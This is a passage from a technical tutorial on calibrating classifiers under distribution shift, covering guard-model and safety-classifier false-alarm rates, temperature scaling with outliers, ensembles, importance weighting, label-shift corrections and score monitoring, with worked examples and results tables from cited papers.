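Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The guard models tended to be overconfident, and their calibration on outputs varied depending on which language model wrote the outputs. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error when labelled validation data were available. All nine guard models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may have larger or smaller errors.

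There are more recent figures for general language models prompted to do the same job. Dhar and colleagues' eight tasks included detecting harmful requests, with data from the WildGuard project, and detecting toxic comments. The table gives the ECE in points.

| Model and task | Uncalibrated | Temperature from the examples in the prompt | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, harmful requests | 46.5 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
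| Gemma 4 E4B, harmful requests | 25.3 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, harmful requests | 16.3 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, toxic comments | 19.9 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, toxic comments | 15.2 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, toxic comments | 10.4 | 7.0 | 3.4 |

For Phi-4-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, detecting harmful requests had the highest uncalibrated error of all eight tasks. A team that prompts a general model to act as a filter shouldn't treat its raw probabilities as reliable estimates of risk, even if the same model is well calibrated on other tasks.

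### Why false-alarm rates change in real use

Operators of a safety classifier often set its threshold by the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags. They collect harmless requests, find the score that only 1% of them exceed, and use that score as the threshold. On real traffic, the false-alarm rate can be several times lower or higher than 1%, because it depends on which harmless requests people send.

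Suppose a classifier with a fixed threshold flags 0.1% of everyday requests and 9.1% of sensitive but harmless ones, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose.

| Harmless requests | Everyday | Sensitive | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated test prompts | 90% | 10% | 1.0% |
| General assistant | 99% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Assistant for a nursing school | 60% | 40% | 3.7% |

A classifier with a fixed threshold can flag requests at different rates on a curated test set and on real traffic because the mix of requests differs. Curated sets often include many sensitive prompts on purpose, because those are the hard cases, and then the rate on general traffic will be lower. But a curated set can also lack things that are common in real use, such as long documents, code or other languages. If the classifier flags those more often, the rate on real traffic will be higher.

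A strictly increasing calibrator can't correct the flag rate on real traffic, because a threshold that flags 1% of the curated prompts flags the same requests with or without the calibrator. Setting that rate requires scores from real traffic.

The share of harmful requests has a different effect. Under pure label shift, the false-alarm rate stays the same, because it concerns only harmless requests. What changes is the meaning of a flag. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. If half of all requests are harmful, as in many benchmarks, 99% of the flagged requests are harmful. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the figure is

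$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.90}{0.001 \times 0.90 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8\%.$$

The classifier's probabilities would need the odds correction for label shift.

The unit of measurement can also change, because most curated prompts are single messages, while people have conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 2% of harmless 20-message conversations. Errors within a conversation are usually related, so the real figure is probably lower, but it can still be many times the per-message rate.

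Measuring the false-alarm rate on real traffic takes relatively little labelling, because reviewers only need to check the flagged requests. Suppose a classifier flags 300 of 100,000 requests and reviewers find that 240 of those were harmless. Since almost all the traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate is about 240 in 100,000, or 0.24%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.21% to 0.27%. With 10,000 requests and 24 false alarms, the interval would be about three times as wide.

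*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers raised the share of refused requests in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, most of the additional refusals were false alarms. The figure applies to that mix of users, so a service for chemists or nurses would have to measure its own.

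## Improving robustness without data from the new distribution

A calibrator fitted only on in-distribution data usually leaves a classifier overconfident on harder data. A team that can't get any of the new data in advance can make the calibration set more varied, for example by adding noise, unrelated images or data from several known sources. It can also let the temperature depend on the input, so that unusual inputs get lower confidence. Several papers propose elaborate ways of doing this, but in the broadest comparison so far, plain temperature scaling with some unrelated images in the calibration set did about as well as any other method for single networks.

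### Adding noise to the calibration set

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, fit calibrators on noisy copies of the calibration images. They choose the noise so that the copies cover the whole range of accuracy, from normal performance down to guessing. The paper's *Supplementary Material* gives the algorithm:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the clean calibration images. With $K$ classes, random guessing would have an accuracy of $1/K$.
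2. Space ten target accuracies evenly between those two values.
3. For each target, search for the amount of Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel) that brings the frozen classifier to that accuracy.
4. Make a copy of every calibration image with that much noise, and keep the original label.
5. Fit the calibrator as usual on all ten copies together.

If a ten-class classifier gets 91% of clean images right, the target accuracies are 91%, 82%, 73% and so on down to 10%. A thousand calibration images become ten thousand, and the classifier's average accuracy on them is about 50%.

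On CIFAR-10, the test images were rotated, shifted, sheared or zoomed, so they looked very different from the noisy calibration images. The noisy calibration set still lowered the average ECE of temperature scaling for all four networks, from 0.158 to 0.053 in the best case and from 0.151 to 0.135 in the worst. On ImageNet, where the test images had blur, fog and similar corruptions, it helped five of seven networks and made almost no difference to a sixth. For the seventh, VGG19, ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.093. The noisy set improved isotonic regression for all 11 networks.

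The test probably overstates how well the method works. Its CIFAR-10 images ranged from undistorted to nearly unrecognisable, much like the calibration set. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues also pooled all ten strengths of a distortion before computing the ECE, which lets underconfidence on mild distortions cancel overconfidence on strong ones. Calibrating on the noisy set raised temperature scaling's ECE on clean images to about that of the uncalibrated network. Isotonic regression stayed well calibrated on clean images, but it can change predictions, and it lowered accuracy when the calibration set was small.

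More realistic corruptions don't necessarily make a better calibration set. For one CIFAR-10 network, temperature scaling had an expected calibration error of 0.102 when fitted on images with speckle noise, blur, spatter and colour changes, compared with 0.053 when fitted on images with graded Gaussian noise.

Another method, from *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023), fits separate calibrators for easy and hard images and blends them, but it needs unlabelled inputs from the new distribution to set the blend.

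### Learning from several known sources

A varied calibration set doesn't help much if one temperature has to fit all of it. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this on ImageNet-C. It treats each corruption at each strength as a separate domain, which gives 76 domains including the clean photos. A single temperature fitted on the pooled data gave good calibration on that data overall, but much worse calibration on individual domains, such as the strongest Gaussian noise. Opposite errors cancel when the data are pooled, as in the earlier example of the two hospitals.

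Yu and colleagues instead predict a temperature for each image:

1. Fit a separate temperature on each known domain.
2. Run the calibration images through the network and save each image's features, the numbers that reach the last layer. Pair them with the temperature of the image's domain.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the features.
4. For a new image, compute the features, predict the temperature and divide the logits by it.

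The method doesn't need to know which domain a new image comes from. The next table gives the average ECE on new domains for a ResNet-50, in percentage points. Both methods used the same labelled data, so the comparison is fair.

| Data | Known domains | New domains | One pooled temperature | Predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Clean photos, severities 1 and 5 | Severities 2 to 4 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
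| Microscope images of cells | 4 experiments | 14 experiments | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| Photos of landmarks | 30 groups of photos | 14 groups | 10.8 | 9.8 |

The ImageNet-C test is fairly easy because the new severities lie between known ones. The microscope result is more impressive, since only four experiments were available for fitting. Mean confidence also predicted accuracy on those new experiments with an average error of 4.8 points instead of 13.7. In each dataset, the method beat the pooled temperature on more than half of the new domains and was slightly worse on the others.

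The method requires labelled data from several domains. Roschewitz and colleagues call it highly impractical to assume that a team has such data and that the data reliably cover future shifts. That is true for a single clinic, but a hospital network or a company with hundreds of cameras may already have the data. Yu and colleagues also prove an error bound which suggests that good calibration on every known domain carries over to a new domain that resembles some mixture of them.

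### Giving unusual inputs a higher temperature

Other methods adjust the temperature for each input without labels from several domains. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, start from the idea that a network is less reliable on images unlike those it trained on. Their density-aware calibration measures this inside the network:

1. Run training images through the network and save their features at several layers, scaled to length 1.
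2. For a new image, find the distance $s_l$ at each layer $l$ to its $k$-th nearest training image. They use $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10.
3. Divide the image's logits by
$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\, s_l(x), \qquad w_l \ge 0.$$
4. Pass the result to an ordinary calibrator, such as temperature scaling.

They fit the weights on the in-distribution calibration set by minimising squared error. Since the layer weights can't be negative, a larger distance never raises confidence. For example, with one layer, $w_0 = 0.8$ and $w_1 = 1.5$, an image at distance 0.4 gets a temperature of 1.4, and an image at distance 1.0 gets 2.3. If there are two classes and each image has a gap of 3 between its logits, the confidences are 0.90 and 0.79.

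Adding this step to temperature scaling lowered the average ECE over clean and corrupted images for all 12 networks in the paper, but by very different amounts. On CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 11.5 to 6.5 points for one network and from 8.80 to 8.77 for another. For a Vision Transformer, temperature scaling alone had raised the average from 3.8 to 4.2, and the extra step brought it back to 3.8.

The weights come only from familiar images, so the method relies on the relation between distance and error staying roughly the same for images much further away. It would also miss a shift that greatly reduces accuracy without changing the features much, as cloud did with the satellite encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same idea to 3D object detection, replacing neighbour distances with a learned estimate of how common an object's features are.

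#### Energy

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use only the logits. They calculate a quantity called the energy:

$$F(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The energy contains information that softmax discards. Logits of (4, 2, 1) and (8, 6, 5) both give a confidence of 0.84, but their energies are −4.17 and −8.17. Unfamiliar images and wrong predictions tend to have higher energies, so the energy can help identify them.

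The method first fits an ordinary temperature $T_0$. It then adds unrelated outlier data, such as photos of textures, to the calibration set and counts every prediction on them as wrong. It fits one normal distribution to the energies of correct predictions and another to those of wrong ones. With the densities $P_{\text{right}}$ and $P_{\text{wrong}}$ of these distributions, the temperature is

$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{right}}(F(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(F(x)).$$

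The method lowers the temperature when the energy is typical of correct predictions and raises it when the energy is typical of wrong ones. It chooses $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to minimise squared error on the combined set.

This also worked well on natural shifts in Kim and Kwon's tests. For a DenseNet on the drawings and sculptures in ImageNet-R, the ECE was 24.4 points with temperature scaling and 15.2 with their method.

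#### Confidence ranks

*Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these methods. For each new prediction, the method computes the share $q(x)$ of calibration predictions whose confidence was no higher, and sets the temperature to $T(x) = a(1 - q(x)) + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive. The least confident predictions therefore get the highest temperatures. The method needs only clean data. On CIFAR-100 images with the most severe corruptions, a Vision Transformer had an ECE of 29.3 points with temperature scaling and 9.9 with this method.

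That is a very large improvement, but the baseline was unusually weak. On clean images, temperature scaling lowered the same network's ECE only from 10.8 to 9.4 points, a far smaller reduction than Guo and colleagues achieved with 100 classes. The method looks up ranks in the frozen calibration set, so an image's rank falls when its confidence falls. This makes Chakraborty and colleagues' explanation doubtful, since they argue that ranks stay stable when a shift changes the scale of the logits. A simpler explanation is that corrupted images tend to get low confidence, and the method then lowers it further. Its main tests used only synthetic corruptions as shifts, and it has not been compared with a temperature fitted with outlier data.

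### Giving every method the same data

Kim and Kwon used outlier images with their method but not with the calibrators they compared it to, so any advantage could come from the energy formula or from the extra images. They also ran their method without outliers, which helps separate these two explanations but only partly. The table shows the average ECE over clean and corrupted images, in percentage points.

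| Network and dataset | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling with outliers | Energy method without outliers | Energy method with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 9.3 | not tested | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 12.5 | not tested | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 5.5 | not tested | 5.5 | 4.9 |

On ImageNet, the energy formula alone made no difference, so the improvement depended on the outliers. On the CIFAR datasets, the formula and the outliers both seem to contribute. But the results have no column for a plain temperature with the same outliers, so we can't tell whether that would have done just as well.

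Roschewitz and colleagues filled in that column, using natural shifts in eight tasks:

| Task | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | Subtypes of living things |
| Entity30 | 30 | Subtypes of broader categories |
| Tumours in tissue images | 2 | Hospital and staining |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, share of sick patients |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Equipment, patients, share of sick patients |
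| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | Location, class frequencies |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photos replaced by drawings and paintings, class frequencies |

For every task, the researchers trained six network designs from random weights and fine-tuned four pretrained networks, or five for the medical tasks. They repeated each with five training losses, for a total of 420 models across all tasks. The losses were the standard log loss, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, the last two combined, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly.

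For calibration, they compared temperature scaling, two forms of isotonic regression and the energy method, each with and without the same photos of textures. An ordinary calibrator needs a label for every image, so they gave each outlier a target probability of $1/K$ for every class. They then mixed the outliers into the calibration set and fitted the calibrator as usual.

Among single models trained from scratch, calibrators that used outliers gave the best calibration under shift on every dataset, by both ECE and Brier score. Temperature scaling with outliers was the most consistent, and at least as good as the energy method. A significance test showed a clear effect of adding outliers but no clear difference among the calibrators that used them, which doesn't prove that those calibrators are equal. The test also treated 48 combinations of network and dataset as separate cases, although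 they come from only eight datasets. Still, a more complicated method is hard to justify on this evidence.

Density-aware calibration helped substantially on the mammograms, made the energy method and one form of isotonic regression worse on the tissue images, and changed little on several other datasets. The original paper reported consistent improvements, but on synthetic corruptions.

The best number of outliers depended on the dataset. For most calibrators and datasets, no other number tested was better on both in-distribution and shifted data than an outlier set about 10% of the size of the calibration set.

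The same check is useful for any new method that uses extra data, such as outliers, noisy copies or labels from other hospitals. If a plain temperature fitted on the same data does equally well, the improvement comes from the data.

### Why unrelated images help

With temperature scaling, outliers such as photos of bark and fabric can affect only the temperature. Their target is a uniform distribution, and a higher temperature always brings the prediction closer to it, so they raise the fitted temperature. This usually helps, even if the outliers look nothing like the new data (mammograms from a new scanner, for example), because most of the shifts in these studies make networks overconfident.

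Recall the 100 photos with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse, for which the best temperature was 2. Adding ten outliers changes it as follows:

| Calibration set | Fitted temperature | Confidence on the original photos |
|---|---|---|
| 100 photos | 2.0 | 0.63 |
| With 10 outliers, logits (4, 2, 1) | 2.2 | 0.60 |
| With 10 outliers, logits (8, 4, 2) | 2.8 | 0.55 |

The more confident the network is on the outliers, the more the outliers raise the temperature. The size of the correction therefore depends partly on how overconfident the network is on strange inputs, which clean calibration images can't reveal.

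This explanation fits the experiments. Roschewitz and colleagues found that outliers helped regardless of how closely the textures resembled the task images. When Kim and Kwon replaced photos of house numbers with textures, their method's average ECE changed by less than 0.2 points. Methods that set a temperature for each image can also learn which images need more correction, but this seems to have added little on natural shifts.

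### The cost on familiar data

Raising the temperature above the value that is right for familiar data makes the classifier underconfident on that data. The overconfident model from the earlier example, with a margin of 3.0 on familiar data and 2.4 on shifted data, shows how quickly this happens. The gaps are confidence minus accuracy.

| Temperature | Gap on familiar data | Gap on shifted data |
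|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 2.2 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| 3.0 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| 5.9 | −0.23 | 0 |

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the data will be shifted and how much large errors matter. Measured by the average size of the gap, moving from 1.73 to 2.2 is worthwhile only if more than half of the inputs are shifted. The Brier score penalises large gaps more heavily, and by that measure the move is worthwhile once about 14% of the inputs are shifted.

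Roschewitz and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind on five of their eight datasets. It also occurs with methods that don't adjust a temperature. Lehmann and colleagues replaced the final layer of their satellite classifiers with a Gaussian process, a model that can become less certain far from its training examples. This roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled the ECE on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

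Lowering confidence can also hurt calibration on shifted data. If the new images are easier than the old ones, the network may already be underconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, before calibration, stayed underconfident even under severe shifts. Ordinary calibration helped it greatly on ImageNet-V2 by raising its confidence, and calibrating with outliers would probably have undone part of this improvement. Label shift needs a different correction.

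If software clears scans above 95% confidence, a higher temperature also means that fewer scans reach the threshold, so doctors have to check more of them.

### Ensembles

Ensembles lower confidence more selectively. Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the third gives "dog" 0.7. The networks' average confidence in their own predictions is 0.80, but the ensemble predicts "cat" with a confidence of only 0.67. When the networks all predict the same class, the ensemble's confidence equals their average confidence. Networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar data, where confidence should be lower, so averaging reduces confidence more there.

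Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three models chosen at random from their pool. For every calibration strategy, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models. This agrees with what Ovadia and colleagues found for ensembles on corrupted photos.

Fitting a temperature to each network in an ensemble before averaging their predictions gave better calibration under shift than fitting one temperature to the averaged prediction, though the second method was usually better on in-distribution data. This is probably because averaging calibrated networks raises accuracy and lowers confidence, which leaves the ensemble slightly underconfident on in-distribution data. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes this underconfidence, which would have been useful under shift.

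Outliers often made ensembles worse on shifted data, and even more so on in-distribution data. Averaging already lowers an ensemble's confidence, so lowering it further can easily make it too low.

In the street-scene experiments of *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, ensembling alone didn't reliably correct miscalibration under corruption. Its effect depended on how the predictions were combined and which metric was used.

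### Pretraining and training losses

Pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever calibrator Roschewitz and colleagues used. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the same Vision Transformer was better calibrated when they fine-tuned it from pretrained weights than when they trained it from scratch. Outliers helped the pretrained networks too. Temperature scaling with outliers had the best calibration, averaged over in-distribution and shifted data, on six of the eight datasets. Ensembles of pretrained networks gave the best results overall.

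The choice of training loss matters mainly when no calibrator is fitted. Without one, models trained from scratch with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of eight datasets. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of models trained with the standard loss. Neither technique was as reliable alone, and the combination often worsened calibration on in-distribution data. After calibration, no loss was consistently better than the standard one.

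### Choosing a method

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The budget allows three or more networks | Fine-tune pretrained networks, fit a temperature to each on clean data, then average their probabilities. Leave out the outliers. |
| One network, and most inputs will be harder than the calibration set | Temperature scaling with outliers equal to about 10% of the calibration set |
| One network, and nearly all inputs will be familiar | Temperature scaling without outliers, unless rare confident mistakes are very costly |
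| The calibrated network is underconfident on mildly distorted test images | Temperature scaling without outliers |
| Labels from several hospitals, cameras or other sources | Predicted temperatures, if they beat a pooled temperature on a source left out of the fitting |
| No way to fit a calibrator | Train with label smoothing and entropy regularisation together |

The hospital in the worked split has 2,000 calibration patients, so it would add about 200 photos of textures. It should fit the temperature with and without these photos and report calibration on the in-distribution test set for both fits. The difference measures how much the extra caution worsens in-distribution calibration. If the hospital wants to try density-aware calibration or another specialised method, it can compare that method with temperature scaling on one kind of shift, such as blur, and keep the new scanner and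 hospital B for the final test.

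## Recalibrating with data from the new distribution

The five-step test measures how well a calibrator works after a change that nobody prepared for. Once hospital B is using the pneumonia classifier and its X-rays arrive every day, it is more useful to study how to adapt the calibrator to them. The frozen calibrator then becomes the baseline that the adapted one has to beat. To learn how well the adapted calibrator would work at hospital C, the team has to freeze it and run the test again.

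New inputs usually arrive long before their labels. Methods that use only the inputs have to assume something about what has changed, because unlabelled data alone can't guarantee good calibration.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting refits the calibrator without labels from the new data. It reuses the old labelled examples but gives more weight to those that are more common in the new data. In the wildlife-camera example, 75 of every 100 calibration photos with a confidence of 0.80 are easy and 25 are hard. In the new forest the proportions are reversed. Counting each easy photo as a third and each hard one as three gives the equivalent of 25 easy and 75 hard photos. Their weighted accuracy is 0.60, which is the true accuracy in the new forest.

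The same argument works for any loss $\ell$. With the density ratio from earlier, $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,w(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,\ell].$$

The calibrator with the lowest weighted log loss on the old distribution also has the lowest log loss on the new one. Pampari and Ermon prove this for calibration losses.

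The derivation uses the same $P(y \mid x)$ for the old and new data, so the probability of each label given the input must not have changed. It also divides by $p_{\text{old}}(x)$, so every kind of input in the new data must also occur in the old data. If the calibration set had no night photos, no weighting could make up for their absence.

Even when both conditions hold, uneven weights make the data less informative. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, estimates how many equally weighted examples would be as informative as the weighted ones. It is 43 for the 100 photos above, even though no weight is larger than 3. If a few examples have weights of 50, the fit depends almost entirely on them.

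### Estimating the weights

In practice the weights are unknown. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) gave an early method for estimating them in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They train a domain classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input probability $g$ of being old, the input's weight is $(1-g)/g$. For example, an input that is 75% likely to be new gets a weight of 3. Errors in $g$ cause errors in the weights, so they also apply temperature scaling to the domain classifier. They then fit the main classifier's temperature by minimizing a weighted squared error.

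They tested this on images of handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS), house numbers (SVHN) and office objects. The table shows the ECE, in percentage points, for four of their seven shifts.

| Old → new data | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Weighted temperature scaling | Weighted, with aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
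| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| Office objects: camera photos → Amazon photos | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weighting alone beat ordinary temperature scaling on five of the seven shifts, but only the gain from USPS to MNIST was large, and on two shifts weighting did harm. For the last column, Park and colleagues first trained extra layers to make old and new inputs hard to tell apart, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme. This beat ordinary temperature scaling on all four shifts in the table, but the results varied widely between runs. From MNIST to SVHN, the ECE had a standard deviation of 5.6 points over ten runs, which Park and colleagues attribute mostly to the domain classifier.

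Newer methods try to avoid the weights. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses the transfer condition explained earlier, that each score has to be equally reliable in the old and new data. It adds a penalty to the training loss for violating this condition, so the method changes the network itself.

They compared it with earlier methods on nine combinations of network and digit dataset. The best method without new labels left an ECE between 5 and 38 points, while a reference calibrated with labels from the new data reached 0.3 to 2.5. TransCal, a later importance-weighting method, was usually only slightly better than ordinary temperature scaling. On shifts this large, getting some labels from the new data is likely to help far more than choosing a better method that works without them.

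### When the class frequencies change

Under label shift, the odds formula from earlier corrects the probabilities once the new class frequencies are known. It's possible to estimate these without labels. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Label shift leaves both rates unchanged. If the classifier flags 26% of new patients, the share $b$ who are sick satisfies

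$$0.90\,b + 0.10\,(1-b) = 0.26,$$

so $b$ is 20%. Simply counting the flags would have given 26%.

Another method, expectation maximisation (EM), starts from the old class frequencies. It corrects every patient's probability with the odds formula, averages the corrected probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. Unlike the calculation with flags, EM needs probabilities that are well calibrated on the old data.

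*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that a perfect solution to any one of three problems would solve the other two: calibrating a classifier on new data, estimating the class frequencies in that data, and predicting the classifier's accuracy on it. Calibrated probabilities of disease must average to the share of patients who have it, so class frequencies provide an easy check on calibration. If hospital B's records show pneumonia in 20% of patients but the corrected probabilities average 31%, the correction is wrong.

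Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, choose a temperature for the new data directly. For each class and each bin of scores, they estimate how often the class occurs among new examples:

$$\frac{\text{share of old examples in the bin and the class} \times \text{growth of the class}}{\text{share of new examples in the bin}}$$

For example, if 4% of old examples are in both the bin and the class, the class has become twice as common, and 10% of new examples fall in the bin, the estimate is $0.04 \times 2 / 0.10 = 80\%$. LaSCal picks the temperature that brings the scores closest to these estimates.

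The next table shows results on four datasets. The error is squared, summed over the classes, and multiplied by 100, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Data | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling on old data | EM after calibration on old data | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
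| Wildlife cameras | 19.4 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

LaSCal beat temperature scaling on every dataset, but the older EM approach did slightly better than LaSCal on two of them. LaSCal's striking result on CIFAR-100 may be misleading. Its temperature there was much higher than the other methods', which Popordanoska and colleagues suspect is due to the optimisation. A very high temperature makes a classifier give every class nearly the same probability. The new data contained all 100 classes equally often, so a classifier that gave every class 1% for every photo would have had a calibration error of zero, despite being useless. A proper score would show whether the high temperature had made LaSCal's predictions similarly uninformative.

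LaSCal also needs a lot of data. In a test on tissue images, its error estimates became accurate at around 4,000 examples. The class weights can be unreliable for rare classes. LaSCal also fits only a temperature, which can't add the offset needed to correct for label shift.

### Tests where the true shift was known

When a correction fails on real data, it's hard to tell whether its assumption or its weights were wrong. Afrin and Shihab therefore built artificial shifts from the scores of 12 language-model judges, so they knew the right correction. They fitted Platt scaling on 200 old examples and tested it on 2,000 new ones. The table gives the average Brier score.

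| Artificial shift | Platt scaling | With estimated correction | With exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift designed to need weighting | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

In the first row, answers with low scores were right 75% of the time and answers with high scores 25% of the time. The old data had mostly high scores and the new data mostly low ones. Afrin and Shihab didn't allow Platt scaling a negative slope, so it couldn't fit this pattern and instead predicted roughly the accuracy of the most common scores. Weighting moved the fit to the low scores, and the estimated weights achieved the whole possible gain. Under the mild shift, Platt scaling already fitted well at all scores, so weighting couldn't improve it. None of the methods helped under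 conditional shift.

On real changes of task, the average Brier score was 0.362 both with and without weighting. The domain classifier, which used word counts, typically separated old questions from new ones perfectly (median AUROC 1.0). The weights were still almost equal, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24, although such clear separation would be expected to make them extreme. Maths problems share few words with texts to summarise, for example, so they all look about equally unlike the new data and get nearly the same weight after capping and rescaling. An effective sample size close to the maximum can therefore mean either that little has changed or that the old data are useless for weighting.

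Afrin and Shihab conclude that the tasks barely overlapped, at least in their word counts. But the domain classifier had only 40 texts to separate, so it may also have memorised them. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, demonstrates this risk by randomly splitting inputs from a single distribution into "old" and "new". A domain classifier separated 94% of the examples it trained on, but did little better than chance on others (an AUROC of 0.53). It's worth checking a domain classifier on held-out inputs before concluding that two datasets don't overlap.

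Leong found the same nearly equal weights in three of four safety classifiers. The domain classifiers used the safety models' internal activations, which have up to 4,096 dimensions. Compressing the activations to 32 dimensions restored a useful spread of weights for the two largest models. In that test, the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the results don't show how well weighting works after compression under a pure covariate shift.

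### How many labels a calibrator needs

With labels from the new distribution, we can recalibrate without assuming a type of shift. Fitting a single temperature takes few labels because it mostly has to match average confidence to accuracy. In the invented results from earlier, the old calibrator's mean confidence at hospital B was 90.2% and accuracy was 84.0%, a gap of about 6 points. If all predictions have the same margin, a temperature fitted on $n$ labelled patients sets confidence equal to the accuracy among those patients, so the standard error of that confidence is $\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16 / n}$. A histogram calibrator with ten equally full bins has only $n/10$ patients for each estimate.

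| Labelled patients | Standard error with one temperature | Standard error per bin with ten bins |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 points | too few patients |
| 100 | 4 points | 12 points |
| 400 | 2 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 4 points |

A new temperature fitted to 16 patients would probably be further off than the old calibrator, but one fitted to 100 would probably be better. Sixteen labels were enough for the language-model judges because their original scores were so poorly calibrated. The hospital needs ten times as many labels to estimate ten bins as precisely as one temperature.

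Platt scaling also needs enough examples of both classes, and only about 20 of 100 patients at hospital B have pneumonia. If the main change is in the class frequencies, the team can keep the old slope and refit only the offset, so it again has a single number to fit. With any calibrator, the team should label a random sample of patients and keep some of them for testing.

### Restoring precision by answering fewer cases

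Good calibration on the new data can't make a classifier more accurate, so a system that has to meet a fixed standard may need to answer fewer cases. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for a classifier that identifies the topic of a user's request. It answers only when a trust score is above a threshold, which they set so that at least 90% of its answers should be right. They then raised the share of requests outside the system's scope from about 6% in the original data to 30%.

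| Threshold | Precision (share of answers that were right) | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted with the true frequencies | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Reweighted with estimated frequencies | 0.867 | 0.687 |

With the old threshold, precision was only 0.753. Using the true frequencies raised precision back above the target, but the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. With estimated weights, it answered many more but missed the target. The system gave roughly 30 wrong answers per 1,000 requests with the true frequencies and 90 with the estimated weights. Someone has to handle the unanswered requests, so a team needs to know what share of requests will go unanswered before promising a level of precision.

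Priye and colleagues also simulated conditional shift by turning some confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. The weights are uninformative here because the inputs are as common as before. When they changed 5% of these answers, resetting the threshold with new labels gave a precision of 0.913, and the system answered 52% of requests. At 10%, no threshold passed their statistical test for 90% precision, so the system stopped answering.

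### Monitoring for an outdated calibrator

A team that isn't collecting labels can still monitor the classifier's scores. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores of four safety classifiers with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 95% of reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a level that unshifted traffic rarely reaches.

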